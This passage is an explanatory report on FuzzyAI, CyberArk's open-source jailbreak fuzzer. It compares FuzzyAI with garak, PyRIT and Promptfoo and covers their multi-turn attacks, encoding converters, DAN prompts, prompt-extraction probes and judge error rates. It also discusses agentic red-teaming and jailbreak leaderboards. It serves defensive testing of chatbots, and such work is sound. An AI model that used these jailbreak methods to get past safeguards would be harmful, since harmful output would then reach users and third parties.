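He told the podcast he was surprised by how quickly the tool caught on. By February 2025 the team had received hundreds of messages, opened a group on the chat service Discord and collected more than 250 stars on GitHub. The star count reached 638 in July 2025 and about 1,500 in July 2026. In April 2026 FuzzyAI ranked second by stars among the 15 CyberArk projects listed on SrcLog, an index of GitHub projects.

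A GitHub star is a one-click bookmark. It shows that a user noticed the project, but not that they installed it, found a weakness or fixed one. Contributions are better evidence of an active community, and FuzzyAI had few. In about August 2025, SourcePulse, which tracks open-source projects, counted two proposed code changes and two reported issues over the previous 30 days. Some of these may have come from CyberArk's own staff.

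Yee's catalogue, last updated in August 2025, is a rare independent assessment. She considered FuzzyAI useful for testing small sets of requests, and praised its ready-made attacks and its documentation for writing new ones. Her notes cover the tool's design, not how well its attacks or classifiers work.

Shimony was asked whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose models FuzzyAI attacks, had given any feedback. He answered "Not directly". They may have tried the tool without telling him. Cankurt writes that researchers use FuzzyAI to compare models but gives no example, and no known paper reports results from it. A paper that mentions the tool only in its methods section would be easy to miss.

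### Does it help attackers?

Anyone can download FuzzyAI, so attackers can also use it to find jailbreaks, with the same convenience that Yee praised.

Attackers have misused ARTEX, an unrelated open-source program that uses AI agents to carry out break-ins for authorised security tests. Zorz (2026) reports in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* that its author published it in July 2026 and attackers were using it within weeks. The author stopped sharing the code after the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a breach at a South Korean finance company, but by then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies. CyberArk would not be able to withdraw FuzzyAI either, because users had made 73 copies on GitHub by July 2025 and the licence lets them pass the code on.

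FuzzyAI is less dangerous than ARTEX. ARTEX can enter a company's systems and take data, whereas FuzzyAI gets answers from a model, and the damage depends on the information that model contains and what it can do. No criminal use of FuzzyAI is known to have been reported. Most of its methods were already public, and people looking for a ready-made jailbreak have simpler sources. In April 2026, a GitHub collection of DAN prompts had 11,606 stars, about nine times as many as FuzzyAI. Someone who only wants forbidden text can also download a model with its refusals removed.

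Shimony answered the objection by saying that the tool helps organisations find weaknesses before attackers do. He accepted that jailbreaks can produce harmful content and said the team had "built in guardrails to ensure ethical use". He didn't explain what these were, and the README doesn't describe any. Outsiders can see one safeguard, which is CyberArk's request that people use the tool ethically.

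The argument for publishing FuzzyAI is stronger for companies that build chatbots on other people's models than for the vendors of those models. After a bad test result, these companies can add a filter, reduce the chatbot's permissions or switch models without waiting for the vendor. Those that don't test, or that keep running an old model, remain exposed to attacks that anyone can download. Attack tools are usually defended on the grounds that vendors can then fix the flaws, but this works less well for language models. As Shimony himself pointed out, Microsoft can close a particular hole in Windows, but blocking one jailbreak doesn't prevent new ones.

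## FuzzyAI compared with garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

Companies can test their chatbots with several free tools. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) lists garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo among the most widely adopted. All three test for more kinds of failure than FuzzyAI does, and they suit different ways of working.

### How the other tools work, and who owns them

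Garak is a scanner that runs a large stock of ready-made tests and reports which ones the target fails. Leon Derczynski created it, and the chipmaker NVIDIA now maintains it. NVIDIA's documentation, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, describes its main parts. A generator, named for the model that generates the answers, connects garak to the model or application under test. A probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and a detector checks each answer for that failure. Optional "buffs" change the prompts before garak sends them, for example by translating them.

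Version 0.18.0 of garak, current in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaked data, toxic text, invented facts and much else. By default, garak runs every active probe and collects five answers to each prompt, so its failure rates depend less on any single answer. In NVIDIA's sample results, ChatGPT does much worse than an older GPT-3 model on attacks hidden in encoded text, presumably because it is better at decoding them.

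PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team. Munoz and Minnich (2024) wrote that few existing tools had grown out of practical red teaming. PyRIT provides components that testers combine into their own attacks. In a typical multi-turn attack, one language model writes a message to the target and another judges the reply, and this repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit. Converters can translate or encode a message, or turn it into audio or an image. PyRIT stores every conversation and score in a database.

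The current version of PyRIT has a Python framework, a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT*. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, version 1.0.0 dates from 24 July 2026 and included techniques adapted from garak. PyRIT had reached version 1.2.1 by early December.

Promptfoo users describe their chatbot and their tests in a configuration file. Promptfoo then uses language models to write attacks that fit the description, so a bank's bot and a travel agent's bot get different ones. In the 2025 article *Promptfoo vs Garak*, Promptfoo co-founder Ian Webster contrasts this with garak's "curated library of research‑backed attacks". He was comparing his own product with a rival, and the contrast is weaker now that garak has probes that adapt to the target.

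In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo to build it into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Both companies promised to keep developing the open-source version, and OpenAI now recommends it on its *Red teaming* page for developers.

All four tools have ties to companies with an interest in the results. NVIDIA and Microsoft offer models and guardrails, and Promptfoo's users test OpenAI's models, among others. CyberArk's new owner, Palo Alto Networks (2026), sells a red-teaming product that runs multi-turn tests on chatbots and agents. Because all four tools are open source, users can at least check which prompts a test sends and how it scores the answers.

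The table describes the tools as of late 2026, or the latest date for which there is evidence. The Promptfoo column relies mostly on the company's own descriptions. A build pipeline is the series of automatic steps that check and release each new version of a program.

| | FuzzyAI | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures tested | Mainly jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks, toxic or false answers, and others | Any goal the tester sets, with ready-made scenarios for harmful content, data leaks and others | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, policy violations, misuse of tools |
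| Single-turn or multi-turn | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Media | Text only | Text, with some image and audio probes | Text, images, audio and video | Mainly text; connects to some voice and video models |
| How it judges answers | A classifier the user chooses | A detector matched to each probe | Language models, a Microsoft content filter or the user's own code | Automated grading of tests the user configures |
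| Reporting | Prompts, answers and verdicts; optional database | Detailed logs, a list of successful attacks and HTML reports | Searchable records that users can export | HTML reports that match failures to security standards |
| Build pipelines | Through typed commands or Python | Through typed commands | Through typed commands or Python | Ready-made GitHub integration |
| Maintenance | Last dated code change February 2026; no numbered release by July | NVIDIA; version 0.18.0 in December 2026 | Microsoft; version 1.2.1 in December 2026 | OpenAI purchase announced March 2026; monthly release notes in January |

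### One chatbot, four tests

Suppose an online shop is about to launch a chatbot that can look up orders and issue refunds. The company worries that the bot might write something criminal or offensive, reveal another customer's details, refund the wrong person or make up a returns policy.

FuzzyAI would show which ways of disguising a request get the bot to produce criminal or offensive text. It would detect leaked details only if the company wrote a classifier for them, and it has no ready-made test for wrongful refunds or invented policies.

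Garak would give a broader first picture of the bot's weaknesses. It could connect to the bot over the web and report separate failure rates for jailbreaks, leaks and prompt injection, including attempts to extract the bot's hidden instructions. Promptfoo's *Top Open Source AI Red-Teaming and Fuzzing Tools in 2025* puts a garak run at up to 20,000 prompts, so a company that pays for each answer might start with a selection of them. Garak's general tests for false answers don't cover this shop's returns policy. It has a probe for agents, but its detectors, like FuzzyAI's classifiers, check the bot's replies, so they could miss a refund it wrongly issued.

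With PyRIT, a tester could set "get a refund on someone else's order" as the goal and have an attacking model try to achieve it over several messages, through the shop's own web page if necessary. The record would show how any successful attack worked. This takes more skill than running a scanner, and *BlackIce* (2025), which describes a bundle of red-teaming tools, places PyRIT among those for advanced users.

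PyRIT alone wouldn't show whether any money had moved. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, reports that the tool "does not natively model agent state, authorization, or tool execution". The shop could write a scorer that checks its refund records. The Alliance published the evaluation in June, a month before PyRIT 1.0.0 came out, so some of its other criticisms, such as the lack of a ready-made attack library, may no longer apply.

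Promptfoo would suit a team that changes its bot often. The company could describe its refund rules, have Promptfoo write attacks to test them, and rerun the tests automatically after every change. Promptfoo also advertises tracing, which follows the steps an agent takes, so testers might see the refund request itself as well as the bot's reply. The attacks depend on the description, so Promptfoo may never test a rule the company forgets to mention.

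A shop with time for only one tool would probably learn most from garak or Promptfoo, because three of its four concerns have little to do with forbidden text. FuzzyAI would be more useful as a second tool for testing jailbreaks, although it overlaps with the other tools there too. PyRIT also includes Crescendo, and garak has DAN prompts and TAP, a method that extends PAIR.

### Does FuzzyAI find unknown vulnerabilities?

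In its 2025 list, Promptfoo claims that FuzzyAI "focuses on discovering unknown vulnerabilities through algorithmic variation" and recommends it to teams looking for new kinds of attack.

FuzzyAI's methods only partly fit that description. Most come from papers and posts that CyberArk credits in the README copied by Ecosyste.ms. These methods include ArtPrompt, many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo, the three that Promptfoo mentions first.

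FuzzyAI can find vulnerabilities that a company didn't know its chatbot had, either by running known attacks or by using its PAIR and Genetic methods to generate new wording for them. The reworded prompts are still familiar kinds of attack, however, and the other three tools also have methods that adapt to the target's answers.

Promptfoo competes with FuzzyAI and discloses above the list in its post that it makes one of the tools. It describes FuzzyAI generously but presents it as a tool mainly for research, and recommends Promptfoo for "production-ready red-teaming". The post gives no test results for either tool.

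### How often the tools misjudge answers

A long list of attacks is of limited use if the tool can't detect which ones worked. In October 2024, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues published what they believed was the first hands-on comparison of such tools, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. They tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard's scanner, and Meta's CyberSecEval, which concentrates on insecure code. They ran about 5,000 prompts against four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand to check the tools' classifications.

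All four tools made serious mistakes. Garak's worst error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, when it tried to draw biased or offensive text from the model Command R. The researchers translate this into a margin of error of 26 percentage points, which is larger than the 23% success rate garak reported in that test.

Garak relied mainly on matching words. One word-matching evaluator in the study treated "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it counted an answer as a refusal even though the model had offered to write unethical content. Language-model judges made different mistakes. One recognised the harmful half of a two-part answer but counted the whole answer as a refusal because the other half was a refusal.

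The researchers rated PyRIT's judges, which are language models, the most reliable, but that ranking is less certain than it appears. They report a margin of error of 0.1% for one set of PyRIT's multi-turn tests, yet the set had only 20 prompts, so a single wrong verdict would be an error of 5%. Several other entries are just as small. These figures may be proportions that the paper prints as percentages, in which case 0.1% should be 10%.

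The margins as printed average about 8 points for PyRIT and 9 for Giskard. If the small entries are misprints, the averages rise to about 12 for PyRIT and 11 for Giskard, which puts Giskard ahead. Both tools would still do better than garak and CyberSecEval, which average 15 to 16 points.

The study also shows why a company shouldn't compare success rates from different tools. Garak reported a 55% success rate for jailbreaks of GPT-4o, while PyRIT reported 9%. The tools sent different prompts and judged the answers differently, so the gap is weak evidence about GPT-4o itself.

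Brokman and colleagues wanted regulators to set minimum accuracy standards for the judging component and proposed a shared platform for comparing the tools. AppSec Santa reports that garak 0.14.1 has since added confidence intervals to its success rates. These show how much a result might vary by chance, but they can't correct for a faulty detector unless someone has measured its errors. *AVISE* (2026), which reviews the existing tools, cites a call for people and language models to judge results together.

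The figures are now old, because Brokman and colleagues tested garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, and both tools have changed a great deal since. FuzzyAI came out two months after the study, and no known head-to-head test includes it. Nobody has published error rates for FuzzyAI's classifiers, so users don't know whether those classifiers are better or worse than its rivals'.

### From chatbots to agents

Testers increasingly want to know what a model does with its tools, as well as what it writes. Microsoft (2025) extended its AI Red Teaming Agent, a cloud service built on PyRIT, to systems of agents. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public red-teaming contest with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

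This shift is a problem for classifiers as well as attack methods. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) point out that the data behind most content-safety judges contains few examples of malware or stolen data, so they expect such judges to perform poorly on these harms. FuzzyAI users who rely on a general harmfulness classifier may also get poor results on them.

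Their solution was to train an attacking model that doesn't need a ready-made judge. Given a goal in plain words, one language model writes examples, possible disguises and a marking scheme. The attacking model, a version of the small Qwen3-8B, then practises on a target, and a judge uses the marking scheme to reward successful attacks. The researchers took their goals from garak, kept some out of training and tested the model on those with garak's detectors. Even on these goals, the trained model beat the original Qwen3-8B. Because training and testing used different judges, the model is less likely to have merely learned to fool one of them, though garak's detectors also make mistakes.

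AI systems have also begun to run whole tests. Dheekonda, who had earlier worked on PyRIT, and his colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses from more than 45 attacks, runs them and writes the report. They complain that users of libraries like PyRIT spend more time assembling tests than probing targets. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout over 7,727 trials, with a success rate of about 85%.

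That is an average of more than 11 trials per attack, so a rate that counts attacks will look much higher than one that counts trials. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. The experiment supports their claim about saving labour better than any claim about finding more weaknesses.

OpenAI uses an AI attacker called GPT-Red to harden its own models against prompt injection. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considers it too effective to release. Outside companies have to rely on public tools that may be weaker than the ones vendors use internally.

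Text jailbreaks still matter. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that an attacker could reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300 per model. The safeguards of the other two leading models in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, withstood the tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical-weapons safeguards in a single attempt at 1.4%, and Gemini 4 Neon's at 5.7%.

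Gray Swan draws its attacks from public contests and keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, whereas FuzzyAI's attacks are public and ageing. A text-only tester can still be useful in 2026, but it needs fresh attacks, and a company whose chatbot can issue refunds also needs other tests. FuzzyAI's methods could also be used in a larger system. Dreadnode's agent already uses some of PyRIT's converters, and FuzzyAI's licence would allow similar reuse.
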